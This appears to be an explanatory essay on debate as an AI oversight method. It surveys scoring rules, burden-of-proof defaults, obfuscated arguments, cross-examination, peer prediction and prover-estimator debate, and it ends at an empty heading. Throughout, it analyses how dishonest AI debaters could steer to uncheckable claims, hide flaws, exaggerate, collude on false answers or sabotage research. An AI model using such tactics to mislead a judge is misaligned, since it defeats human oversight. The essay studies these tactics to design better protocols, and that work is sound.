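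For example, a debater that starts with even odds and reaches 55% whenever the judge isn't confused wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% and confuses the judge in the remaining 10%. Its average payoff rises from 0 to +0.09 if a tie is worth 0, but falls to −0.01 if both debaters are penalised. The penalty lowers the payoff more for a debater that is already ahead. One with an 80% chance of winning goes from +0.60 to +0.63 if ties pay 0, but drops to +0.53 if both debaters lose, so the penalty most strongly discourages argument from the debater that is probably right.

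Kovařík's broader worry is collusion. When the payoffs don't add up to a constant, the debaters share an interest in keeping the total high, for example by not pointing out some of each other's flaws. He suggests imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and being wary of any rule that would give them a conflict of interest. He allows that penalising both debaters for confusion might suit other uses of debate, such as improving the judge's own reasoning.

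Zero-sum payoffs don't rule out collusion entirely, because the debaters may disagree about the odds. Kovařík gave the example of two enemies who both want one of them to eat something, because the eater believes it is chocolate and the other believes it is poison. Similarly, two debaters who each expect to lose could both welcome a tie. Kovařík thought this unlikely if the debaters are copies of the same model.

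The scoring in the NYU study could also reward collusion, although in the opposite direction. Each debater received log₂ of the judge's final probability for its answer. At 50-50, both get −1. At 90-10, they get −0.15 and −3.32. If each debater expected to end up at 90% half the time and 10% the other half, each would average −1.74, so both would score higher by keeping the judge undecided. Michael and colleagues used this score to motivate people, but training an AI system on it would reward making debates inconclusive.

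### Demski's case for unequal payoffs

Demski agreed that an extra penalty for unclear debates could discourage honest objections. But he rejected the conclusion that debate must be zero-sum, and proposed scoring each statement as it is made. A debater gets +1 for an apparently decisive answer to the previous argument, and whoever made that argument loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0. The points add up over the debate, which may end after any turn.

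His example is a person who asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office. The second AI gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, which reverses the scores for that turn. The second AI then concedes.

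A beaten debater will concede only if the loss from being refuted is bigger than the gain from replying. Suppose a dishonest reply gains 1, the debate ends right after it with probability p, and the opponent refutes it if the debate continues. If the debater lost only 1 for being refuted, the reply would earn 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is more than the 0 for conceding. With a loss of 2, the reply earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is below 0 when p is less than 1/2.

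Running totals make forcing a tie less attractive, because a debater that has already lost 2 points doesn't get them back by steering the dispute to a locked server. The judge would presumably find an unsupported claim about the library version unconvincing and award no points for it. A zero-sum rule could also use running totals, but Demski thought this would tempt a losing debater to keep lying in the hope of having the last word.

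The scheme fails if dishonest replies are usually available. Demski compared that case to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain a little by doing greater harm to the other. Shah pointed out that the first debater could make a false claim and the second might concede, fearing that the first would answer a true objection with another convincing lie. Refuting the claim earns 1 and risks 2, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that lie succeeding is below 50%. Demski called this "really bad" and later added a note acknowledging that the essay gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring.

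Demski identified one other advantage of his scoring. In a zero-sum debate over two opposing answers, someone usually has to defend the wrong one. If developers had a tool that could detect lying inside a neural network, they couldn't use it to penalise lies without disrupting the debate. Under Demski's scoring, both debaters are supposed to be honest, so developers could use the tool to penalise lies.

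### What unresolved debates cost in training

A debate that ends 50-50 may teach the debaters very little. If 80% of debates end that way, developers need five times as many to get the same number of verdicts. Those verdicts also come from the questions that are easiest to check. Debaters might learn to be honest about those questions but not about claims like the one about the server. Bowman hopes that judges trained where the answers are known will also do well in harder domains, but calls this an open question.

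The shortage is likely to be worst early on, when neither debater can make a fully satisfactory case. A debater that improves from terrible to mediocre gets no credit, because a strict judge still stays at 50-50. Barnes and colleagues were similarly concerned that judges might prefer complete honesty to dishonesty but not reliably reward being less dishonest. When the NYU team used GPT-4 as the debaters, each round gave the judge almost no information on average, and many of the judges' confidences lay between 50% and 60%, most of which a strict judge would have left at 50-50.

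Anthropic's early experiments rewarded the debater according to the difference between the judge model's scores for the two answers, which is zero when the judge is undecided and changes with even small shifts in its confidence. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But the judge always picked an answer, so the experiments did not test what happens when debates can end undecided.

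The effect of discarding unresolved debates depends on the training algorithm. Many algorithms reinforce moves that lead to a payoff above some baseline and discourage moves that lead to a payoff below it. Discarding a debate does neither, so it has the same effect as a payoff equal to the baseline. If the baseline is the average over all debates, which is about 0 between equal opponents, discarding a debate rewards stalling as much as a tie worth 0 would. If the algorithm instead estimates a baseline for each position, the baseline for a losing position might be −0.8. Discarding the debate is then equivalent to a payoff of −0.8, so the debater gains nothing by stalling.

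### When no answer is safer than a wrong one

Outside training, there is a good reason to leave a question open when small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims could change the conclusion. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The proposed training method relies on questions being stable, meaning that such errors don't change the conclusion. The protocol returns no answer to unstable questions, so Buhl and colleagues consider the protocol safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones, and not very useful if most of the relevant questions are unstable.

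Instability is a different problem from an uncheckable leaf, but the same reasoning applies to the leaf if the judge recognises that it can't be checked and the company can do without an answer. The safety case has a similar precaution for finished research papers. The company holds n debates about a paper and uses it only if it is judged true in all of them. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, one in a thousand passes three. But a true paper that passes each debate 80% of the time passes all three just 51% of the time. If the judges share a blind spot, repeating the debate gives much less protection.

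Under a tie rule, an AI system could sabotage useful research by steering each debate to a claim nobody can check. The debates would produce no answers, and the system would never lose for doing this.

Sometimes "this can't be answered" is the right answer, and a debater could win by defending it. Demski asked how debate should handle the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates, if he had fish but no surviving evidence shows it. Shah said the honest response would be that the question can't be answered, or a guess based on the typical Greek diet. If the opponent objected, the debater could challenge it to give a better answer. This works for Plato's lunch because neither debater knows what he ate. By Shah's standard, an honest answer is the one people would want if they knew everything the AI knows, so a debater that knows which library version runs in production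 should name it.

Withholding an answer doesn't have to determine the debaters' reward. A company can refuse to merge the pull request until someone has looked at the server, and still reward the debaters in training by a rule other than a tie.

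## Ruling against the side that bears the burden of proof

Under a tie rule, a losing debater can get a 0 instead of a loss if the final claim stays unsettled. A designer can remove this option for one debater by deciding in advance which side loses in that case. Courts do this too, because a judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced still has to rule for someone.

In the US Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the result depended on which side had the burden of proof. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought their school district's plan for him was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge called the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.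 An appeals court moved the burden back, the Supreme Court agreed, and the parents lost.

The Court started from the usual default that whoever asks for a change must prove the case for it. The parents' best argument was that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. The Court replied that this principle has many exceptions and that parents could see the school's records and get an independent evaluation at public expense. In an AI debate, the principle would usually favour neither side, because the debaters are copies of one model and know much the same things. The Court also expected very few cases to end with the evidence exactly balanced. AI debaters can steer towards claims that the judge cannot settle, so the default may decide debates far more often than it decides lawsuits.

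Competitive debating has a similar default, called presumption. Rutledge (2000), in *Government's Defense of the Status Quo*, says the side opposing the motion traditionally wins unless the proposing side proves it, which prevents ties. Some people defend this as compensation for the proposing side's advantages of speaking first and last and choosing what case to argue. The forum post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) describes a similar trade in American policy debate, where the affirmative team has to prove its case but gets the last speech, in which it may not introduce new arguments. Rutledge reports that proposing teams lost about 60% of rounds at most major American parliamentary tournaments, and thinks this was partly because judges demanded a high standard of proof.

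Rutledge would prefer a presumption in favour of existing arrangements, since changing them carries risks that the debaters may not have mentioned. For a pull request, that puts the burden of proof on the proposer, because merging it changes a working program. But many questions used in training have no existing arrangement to protect. For those questions, the choice of default depends on how it would change the debaters' behaviour.

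### Proposer or challenger?

Under this rule, the proposer loses whenever the final claim stays unsettled. The rationale is that the proposer chose how to break down its argument and could have chosen steps the judge can check. In the locked server example, it could have bundled a copy of the library with the program, so that the version installed in production no longer mattered. If checkable support was easy to provide, its absence is a reason for suspicion. Economists study this inference in disclosure theory. The rule also ensures that the proposer gains nothing by hiding a falsehood on the server.

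Under this rule, a challenger can win against a true claim by finding one step the judge cannot check. The challenger earns +1 for this, whereas a tie rule would give it 0. A challenger that has run out of real objections will therefore look for missing logs, private servers and unpublished data.

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI put the burden of proof on the challenger by assuming that an argument is correct if the challenger cannot show a flaw in it. This rule stops a challenger from defeating every argument by asking for one more proof. It also fits the logic of recursive debate, since a challenger that knew of a flaw the judge could check should have disputed that flaw instead. But it also lets a proposer with a false claim put the falsehood in a step the judge cannot check and get +1.

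A default ruling for either side tends to become less accurate as the debaters learn to use it, even if the designer picks the side that is usually right. Suppose the proposer's claim is true at a share t of uncheckable leaves. The debater on the true side averages 2t − 1 if unsettled claims go to the proposer and 1 − 2t if they go to the challenger. With t at 70%, those averages are +0.4 and −0.4, so the designer should rule for the proposer. But proposers with false claims will then steer towards uncheckable leaves, and t will fall. If the designer rules for the challenger instead, challengers will steer true claims to those leaves, and t will rise.

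A third option is to rule against whoever made the uncheckable statement. This rule could penalise either debater, so neither could count on winning by taking the dispute to the server. It requires a fair way to decide who is responsible, which is difficult.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

OpenAI's 2019 assumption caused problems even where the judge could check the final claim. In one of the 2019 debates, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster, suggested that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where, and under OpenAI's assumption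 it would win.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), concluded that a dishonest debater can often construct such obfuscated arguments on purpose. Their simplest illustration asks whether RSA-2048, a product of two primes too large for anyone to find, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that it does, and supports the test with a proof in two steps:

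1. Lemma L is true.
2. If lemma L is true, the test is always right when it reports that a number can be factored.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could find the factors by trying other values of X. It can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

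This trick doesn't need large primes. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims, A and "if A, then F", is false. If A is false, the second claim is true, because in formal logic "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. If A is true, the second claim is false. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. To defend A, it picks another fifty-fifty statement B and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. Defending the second claim the same way gives four claims, and the one false claim is equally likely to be any of them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a challenger that has to guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

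The debater looks for a subclaim that an honest debater might make, that supports its answer, and that has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, it either ends up defending something true or has collected many useful falsehoods that it is allowed to assume in the debate.

An honest argument under attack can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, one debater presents a long argument and says it is very unlikely to contain a mistake, while the opponent insists that it does but cannot say where. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial argument trees for the honest answers to some of their physics problems. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already around 30 claims. The largest disagreement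 about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

The judge cannot distrust an argument just because it is long. An expert often knows an answer through concepts or experience that the judge lacks, and then has to justify it in steps the judge can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this justification can be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own computation is short.

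Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 example would really defeat a debate, because the proof behind a primality test is short and an opponent should be able to find any mistake in it without factoring the number. In physics, however, the honest debater may have only a feeling that one approach is cleaner than another, which is hard to turn into an argument for a layperson. How often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice is uncertain. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes was still pessimistic, but said that the team had written and looked over a number of these arguments without robustly showing by experiment that debaters can produce them in general.

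If obfuscated arguments are common, the judge cannot safely put the burden of proof on either side. If the challenger has to show a flaw, the judge accepts the false claim F in 1,023 of 1,024 ten-round debates. If the proposer loses whenever the challenger insists that a hidden flaw exists, the judge also rejects long arguments that are correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument deserves trust only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the conclusion is false. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that only many mistakes could make its conclusion false. If it is short, the debaters could skip the debate and write out every step for a model trained to imitate a human checker.

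A calculation in the 2019 work shows why robustness helps. Suppose a false conclusion rests on k errors spread evenly through an argument. Each time the challenger picks half of the argument at random, it keeps about half of the errors, so it probably still has one after log₂ k rounds, which is about ten rounds for 1,000 errors. If there is only one error, the challenger has an even chance of losing it in the first round.

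### Finding out who was evasive

Ruling against whoever made the uncheckable statement would avoid a fixed default, but it would not settle the locked server example, because the challenger's denial is as hard to check as the proposer's claim. Ruling against whoever first relied on the version would penalise the proposer, which cited the documentation. Yet the proposer may have had plenty of checkable evidence for the rest of its case, and the challenger picked the one fact the judge could not look up. Ruling against whoever first mentioned production would penalise the challenger, even if its objection is correct and important.

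Vague statements raise a similar problem. Barnes and colleagues wrote that a judge cannot simply rule against a debater for being ambiguous, because honest debaters are inevitably ambiguous too. Their debaters had only 250 characters for a claim and its support, so even "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume of ice under the water, the larger amount of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, or displaced air.

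Cross-examining an earlier copy of a debater gives the judge better evidence about who is being evasive, because the copy doesn't know where the debate has gone since. In the iceberg debate, the challenger asks whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. If the copy says the ice alone, the challenger attacks the inference that greater displacement spills water. If the copy includes the air, the challenger attacks the claim that displacement increases. Because the debaters are copies of the same model, the challenger can usually predict the answer and choose its target accordingly.

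The dishonest debater could have its copies answer at random, but the challenger may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge a contradiction. If the copy refuses to commit to an answer, the challenger can show the judge that too, and the debater should no longer be able to rely on the phrase in its argument.

In cross-examination about the server claim, the challenger could ask a copy of the proposer, saved when it first cited the documentation, whether it had evidence of which version production runs or was assuming that the documentation matched. If the copy says it was assuming and the proposer now claims to know, the judge has a reason to hold the proposer responsible, even though the version is still unknown. Cross-examination won't catch a proposer that planned its lie from the start, because it can give the same answer every time. It also won't expose an obfuscated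 argument, because the dishonest debater can't locate the flaw itself and can answer consistently without hiding anything.

Honest debaters can also look evasive. The 2019 rules let the questioner choose which of the ten or so answers it received to show the judge. If an honest copy gives a careless answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Showing the judge all ten would help. Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might be unstable. A debater does better if its copies agree with each other but are unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model, and they thought this game probably has no equilibrium.

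In the later rules that Barnes and Christiano describe, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. This can discourage detours without anyone having to decide who was unclear. If both debaters are willing to give up the points, the organisers pick one at random. An honest debater that keeps doing so will reach the flaw in its opponent's argument, win and recover the points. Barnes explained on AXRP that without this penalty, a dishonest debater could keep turning to some pointless question and force a draw.

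A fee large enough to deter a dishonest debater can also penalize an honest one. Suppose a tie scores 0, and a debater with a 10% chance of winning, and so an average score of −0.8, needs six choices to bring the debate to the locked server. At 0.1 points per choice, it ends with −0.6, so the detour still improves its score. At 0.15, it ends with −0.9 and would do better to stay. But an honest debater that needs six choices to expose a lie also loses 0.9 points in fees, and keeps only 0.1 of its win. If its path ends at something the judge cannot check, it ends with −0.9, almost as low a score as if it had been lying.

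### Losing for a fragile argument

Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen put a different burden on the proposer in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, the proposer loses if its argument is too easy to overturn, even if no one finds an error in it.

In each round, the proposer breaks its claim into q subclaims and says which of them are true. A rule that everyone accepts beforehand, such as a majority vote, turns those answers into a verdict on the claim. If the challenger shows that the verdict is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random for the next round. After d rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim.

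In the paper's example, an AI agent has done a piece of social science research and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The proposer says that two thirds do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most half of the papers really support it, so the proposer must be wrong about at least one sixth of all papers. The challenger picks a paper at random from the two thirds and finds a false one with probability of at least

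(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

The challenger doesn't need to know beforehand which papers are false. It only has to understand how the subclaims fit together, which is how the protocol gets around obfuscated arguments.

Suppose the proposer says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. If just one of those 50 does not, the majority is reversed, and checking one of the 50 at random would find that paper only one time in 50. The challenger can point this out and win without reading any of the papers.

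To measure sensitivity in general, give each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more. Choose the weights so that any set of errors that would reverse the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ (known in complexity theory as fractional block sensitivity) is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims for which this is possible:

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q).

The challenger picks subclaim i with probability t_i / ρ, where t_i is the subclaim's weight and ρ is the sum of all the weights. If the verdict is wrong, the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the majority example with two thirds in favour, ρ is 4. If the claim requires all q subclaims to be true, any single error reverses the verdict, so every weight has to be 1 and ρ equals q.

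Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least

(1/ρ)^d.

With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, a proposer with a false claim has a 1 in 64 chance of losing a single debate. If the organisers repeat the debate 191 times, they have at least a 95% chance of catching the proposer at least once. By comparison, if each claim rests on 99 papers or similar subclaims, checking everything would mean checking 99³, or 970,299, final claims. A single loss is conclusive in the model, because an honest proposer that knows a breakdown with low enough sensitivity always wins.

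Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for answers. To reach the right verdict with probability of at least 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false, a checker needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

answers. With a sensitivity of 4, three rounds and a 5% error rate, that comes to 58. The result holds even if the checker sees the whole tree of subclaims, has an honest challenger's help and can talk to the proposer as much as it likes. It assumes that each final claim asks the human a different question. To beat this limit, a protocol would have to use something about how human judgment works, and Li and colleagues doubt that the known mathematical methods for doing so could apply to people.

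Under this rule, a proposer can lose even when it is right, because for some true claims it can find only a fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in prover-estimator debate, which also makes one side lose when no flaw is found. Li and colleagues consider it natural to require a robust argument for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgment, since people should be suspicious of any argument on such questions that one mistake can overturn.

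### When some of the papers are missing

Human judgment settles every final claim in this model, so the protocol has no rule for a paper that the judge cannot read. To extend the example beyond the paper by Li and colleagues, suppose a proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support its claim, but the judge cannot obtain 17 of those 66. If the proposer is honest, all 66 support the claim, but if it is lying about exactly those 17, only 49 do, which is one short of a majority.

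If the judge rules for the proposer when a leaf is unsettled, the dishonest proposer never loses. However many times the debate is repeated, the challenger will pick either a paper that really supports the claim or one that nobody can check. If the judge rules against the proposer when a leaf is unsettled, one random check catches the dishonest proposer with probability 17/66, or about 26%. But the honest proposer loses equally often, because the judge cannot read the uncheckable papers in its case either.

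Any other payoff for an unsettled leaf fails in the same way. If it pays the proposer v, both proposers average

(49 + 17v)/66

per check. With ties worth 0, that is +0.74 for each of them. Since the two cases look identical to the judge, no choice of v can reward the honest proposer more.

The choice matters more when fewer papers are missing. The table assumes the dishonest proposer still needs 17 false papers and hides as many of them as it can among the missing ones.

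| Missing papers | Liar loses, if unsettled leaves favour the proposer | Honest proposer loses, same rule | Liar loses, if unsettled leaves count against the proposer | Honest proposer loses, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| 6 | 17% | 0% | 26% | 9% |
| 16 | 1.5% | 0% | 26% | 24% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% | 26% | 26% |

The liar loses more often than the honest proposer, and by the same amount under both rules, because the difference comes entirely from false papers the judge can read. But ruling for the proposer when a paper is missing has an advantage if the organisers repeat the debate. An honest proposer then never loses, so they can reject a claim after a single loss. If six papers are missing and count against the proposer, an honest one has a 61% chance of losing at least once in ten checks, so the organisers would have to compare how often proposers lose.

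These figures also assume that the challenger picks papers at random. If missing papers count against the proposer, a challenger that wants to win would pick a missing paper every time, and an honest proposer would lose every debate. To prevent this, the organisers would have to pick the papers at random themselves.

It would be better to deal with the missing papers before the debate starts. The organisers can try to obtain all 66 and require the proposer to win its majority using only the papers they obtain. If six are missing, a dishonest proposer has to lie about at least 11 of the remaining 60, so a random check catches it at least 18% of the time, and an honest proposer never loses. If 17 are missing, only 49 remain, and the proposer loses without a debate, whether or not it is honest.

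This works when the other papers can make up for the missing ones. In the locked server example, the pull request is correct only if production runs the right version of the library, and no other evidence in the transcript can replace that fact. The proposer would have to change the code to work with either version. A proposer that can't do this loses, even if it knows that production runs the right one.

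## Asking for probabilities and scoring them

A debater that has seen the deployment records and one that is guessing can both claim that production runs the documented version of the library. If a rule required each debater to give a probability and rewarded accuracy, the guesser would do better to admit that it is unsure. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that they needed such a rule even for claims the judge can settle.

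In their example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose probability was closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, exaggerating earns an average of +0.96. Debaters trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

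### Paying for accuracy

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives speakers the highest score on average when they state what they believe. One such rule, the logarithmic score, gives a debater the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Scores are never above zero, and a debater that assigned the outcome a probability near zero gets a very negative score.

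| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true (98% of the time) | Score if it is false (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The exaggerator still does slightly better in 98 cases out of 100, but loses more than that in the other two. The same holds for any belief. If a debater believes a claim with probability b and states s, it expects to score

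b ln s + (1 − b) ln(1 − s),

which is highest when s = b.

To keep the game zero-sum, the organisers can set each debater's reward to its own score minus its opponent's. The exaggerator then gains 0.02 when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average of −0.086. Barnes and Christiano informally describe this difference as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other, and they train debaters to maximise it instead of their chance of winning.

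The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The honest debater also does better under this rule, but only slightly, averaging 0.0196 against 0.0200 for one who exaggerates. It would take many debates for such a small difference to affect training, so the logarithmic score is better at discouraging exaggeration close to certainty. However, under the logarithmic score, one confident mistake can outweigh hundreds of good answers.

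### Claims that depend on each other

Separate probabilities can misrepresent what a debater knows. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater's opponent claims that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. If we set aside the case where X lies between the two factors and both claims are false, the honest debater knows that exactly one claim is false, but thinks each equally likely to be the false one. If it gives each claim 50% and the judge treats them as independent, the judge concludes that both are true with probability 25%, even though the honest debater knows that the probability is 0.

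Barnes and Christiano therefore have both debaters condition their answers on the earlier answers of the debater who wrote the questions. The honest debater gives the first claim 50%, and gives the second 0% if the first is true. Whichever claim is false, its logarithmic score for the pair is ln 0.5, or −0.69, because it is certain of the second answer once it knows the first. Two independent guesses of 50% would score worse, at −1.39, and a dishonest debater that gave both claims 99% would score −4.62.

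### Without an outcome

All of these scores depend on whether the claim was true. If nobody ever looks at the locked server, the organisers cannot tell whether to use the column for a true claim or the column for a false one. If one debater says 95% and the other says 30%, the organisers cannot use the scoring rule to decide which of them gets paid.

A branch of economics called peer prediction tries to do without the outcome by scoring people's reports against one another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, the expert, predicts one model's answer with and without seeing another's. The model whose answer the expert saw receives

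ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict what other informed models say. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, because it only has to predict answers, not judge them.

For example, the organisers might ask two models separately which version of a library is running in production. The expert gives each model a 70% chance of answering "documented", and raises this to 95% for one model if the other gives that answer. If both say "documented", each scores ln(0.95/0.7), or +0.31. If the other model answers honestly, a model that believes the documented version is running has an expected score of +0.20 for saying so and −1.65 for saying "another version".

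Qiu and colleagues show that honest answering is an equilibrium when everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pools of models and experts are large and varied. But these theorems concern a model that lies on its own, and Qiu and colleagues name collusion as a limitation that needs further research.

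The example shows how models can score higher by agreeing on false answers. If both models always answer "another version", an expert that expects honesty treats the match as surprising and informative, and each model scores ln(0.883/0.3), or +1.08, every time, compared with an average of +0.36 for honest models. An expert that learned this pattern would predict the answer in advance, and the models would score zero. The models could then agree to give the opposite of the honest answer, and once the expert had adjusted, they would score exactly as much as honest models. Debaters that are copies of one model might adopt such a convention without communicating, and two copies are not a large or varied pool.

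In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. One copy had instructions to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. The team first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The second round restored most of the accuracy lost in the first, and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. In separate tests, ordinary judge models did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

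This is good evidence that a weak expert can pick out a lone liar. But three of the four participants were honest, so what they agreed on was usually true. An uncheckable leaf has two debaters, both trained to win, and they may agree only because they have found an answer that gets rewarded.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use probabilities differently. In their protocol, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims, much as a proposer does, and its opponent, an estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. This helps with obfuscated arguments because the estimator can express uncertainty about where the flaw is without losing.

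The debate has d levels of subclaims and a number r between 0 and 1 that sets the stakes. It runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the original question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes. The organisers draw yes or no at random with that probability, and pay the prover r^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
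3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, conditional on the answers to the earlier ones. The organisers draw an answer to each at random, using these probabilities.
4. A rule that both sides accepted beforehand turns the drawn answers into a verdict v on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover collects or pays out on its bet.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
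6. At the last level, the oracle answers the leaf claim, and its answer takes the place of v.

If the estimator gave the current claim probability p, the bet pays the prover

r^k × b × (v − p).

Here b is +1 for a bet that p is too low, −1 for a bet that it is too high, and 0 for a bet that it is about right. The level k counts down to 0, so the stakes grow by a factor of 1/r each round and reach 1 in the last. The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's.

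Between levels, the bets test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Suppose it gives a claim 90%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. A prover that bets "too high" then earns 0.3 times the stake on average. The estimator can avoid this by keeping its probabilities consistent, but if its first probability was wrong, it has to carry the error down into the subclaims. In the last round, the oracle exposes any error that remains.

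### One hidden flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose the prover defends a false claim that would follow from ten subclaims. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. But the estimator knows the main claim is false, perhaps from a quick test like the one for primes, and gives it a probability of 0%.

The estimator then has to spread its doubt over the subclaims. If it gave each of the ten an independent 90%, the drawn answers would all be "true" 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time, and a prover that bet "too low" on the main claim would earn 0.35 times the stake. The estimator prevents this by giving conditional probabilities under which exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every draw then contains one false answer, so the verdict is always "false", which matches the estimator's 0% for the main claim.

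The prover picks a subclaim, to which the estimator has given 90%. If the prover bets "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting "too high" also earns 0 on average. The prover can hide the flaw again among ten smaller claims, and after six levels the estimator gives the leaf a probability of 99.9999%. The leaf is almost certainly true, as it would be in an ordinary recursive debate, but a true leaf now earns the prover only a millionth of the last stake. The prover gets no starting reward either, because the estimator gave the prover's answer a probability of 0.

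For this to work, the next round must use the estimator's overall probability for a subclaim. If the random draw makes the first nine subclaims true, the estimator's probability for the tenth, conditional on those nine, is 0%, and a prover that could bet against it would win nine times out of ten. The paper's proofs use the overall probability, although its step-by-step rules pass on the conditional one.

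### When honesty pays

The theory makes two promises. The first, called completeness, is that an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least a certain reward whatever the estimator does. Soundness is the corresponding limit on a dishonest prover. For every strategy the prover might adopt, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold its average reward to

r^(d+1) × (share of questions the prover answers correctly) + η,

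where η is a small error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one.

Completeness requires stability, as a debate that breaks the main claim into subclaims only once shows. Let r be ¼, so the stakes are 1/16 at the start, ¼ in the first round and 1 in the last. Suppose the main claim is true. An honest estimator would concede this and give the prover a reward of 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of 0%, and to stay consistent it has to place enough doubt on the subclaims to imply that the main claim is false.

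| What the true claim rests on | Doubt the estimator must place on each true subclaim | Prover's payoff if the estimator keeps up the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subclaims, all needed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 subclaims, all needed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A majority of 99 subclaims, 66 of them true | 0.26 | 0.26 |

When the claim needs all 100 subclaims, the estimator loses 0.01 by lying but avoids a loss of 0.0625. It therefore does best by denying a true claim, and the honest prover loses most of its reward. In the other two cases, lying would leave the estimator worse off. The organisers could protect the 100-step argument by setting r to 1/100, but the starting reward would then be one ten-thousandth of the last stake.

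*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) assumes stability only for completeness, so the limit on dishonest provers holds without it. Both guarantees also depend on what the debaters know. An honest prover must know the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and the estimator must have much the same knowledge as the prover. When asked about a flaw that only the prover can see, Irving replied that the prover and estimator should be the same model or similar ones, and that the argument fails if the prover is much stronger than the estimator.

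### What the correction changed

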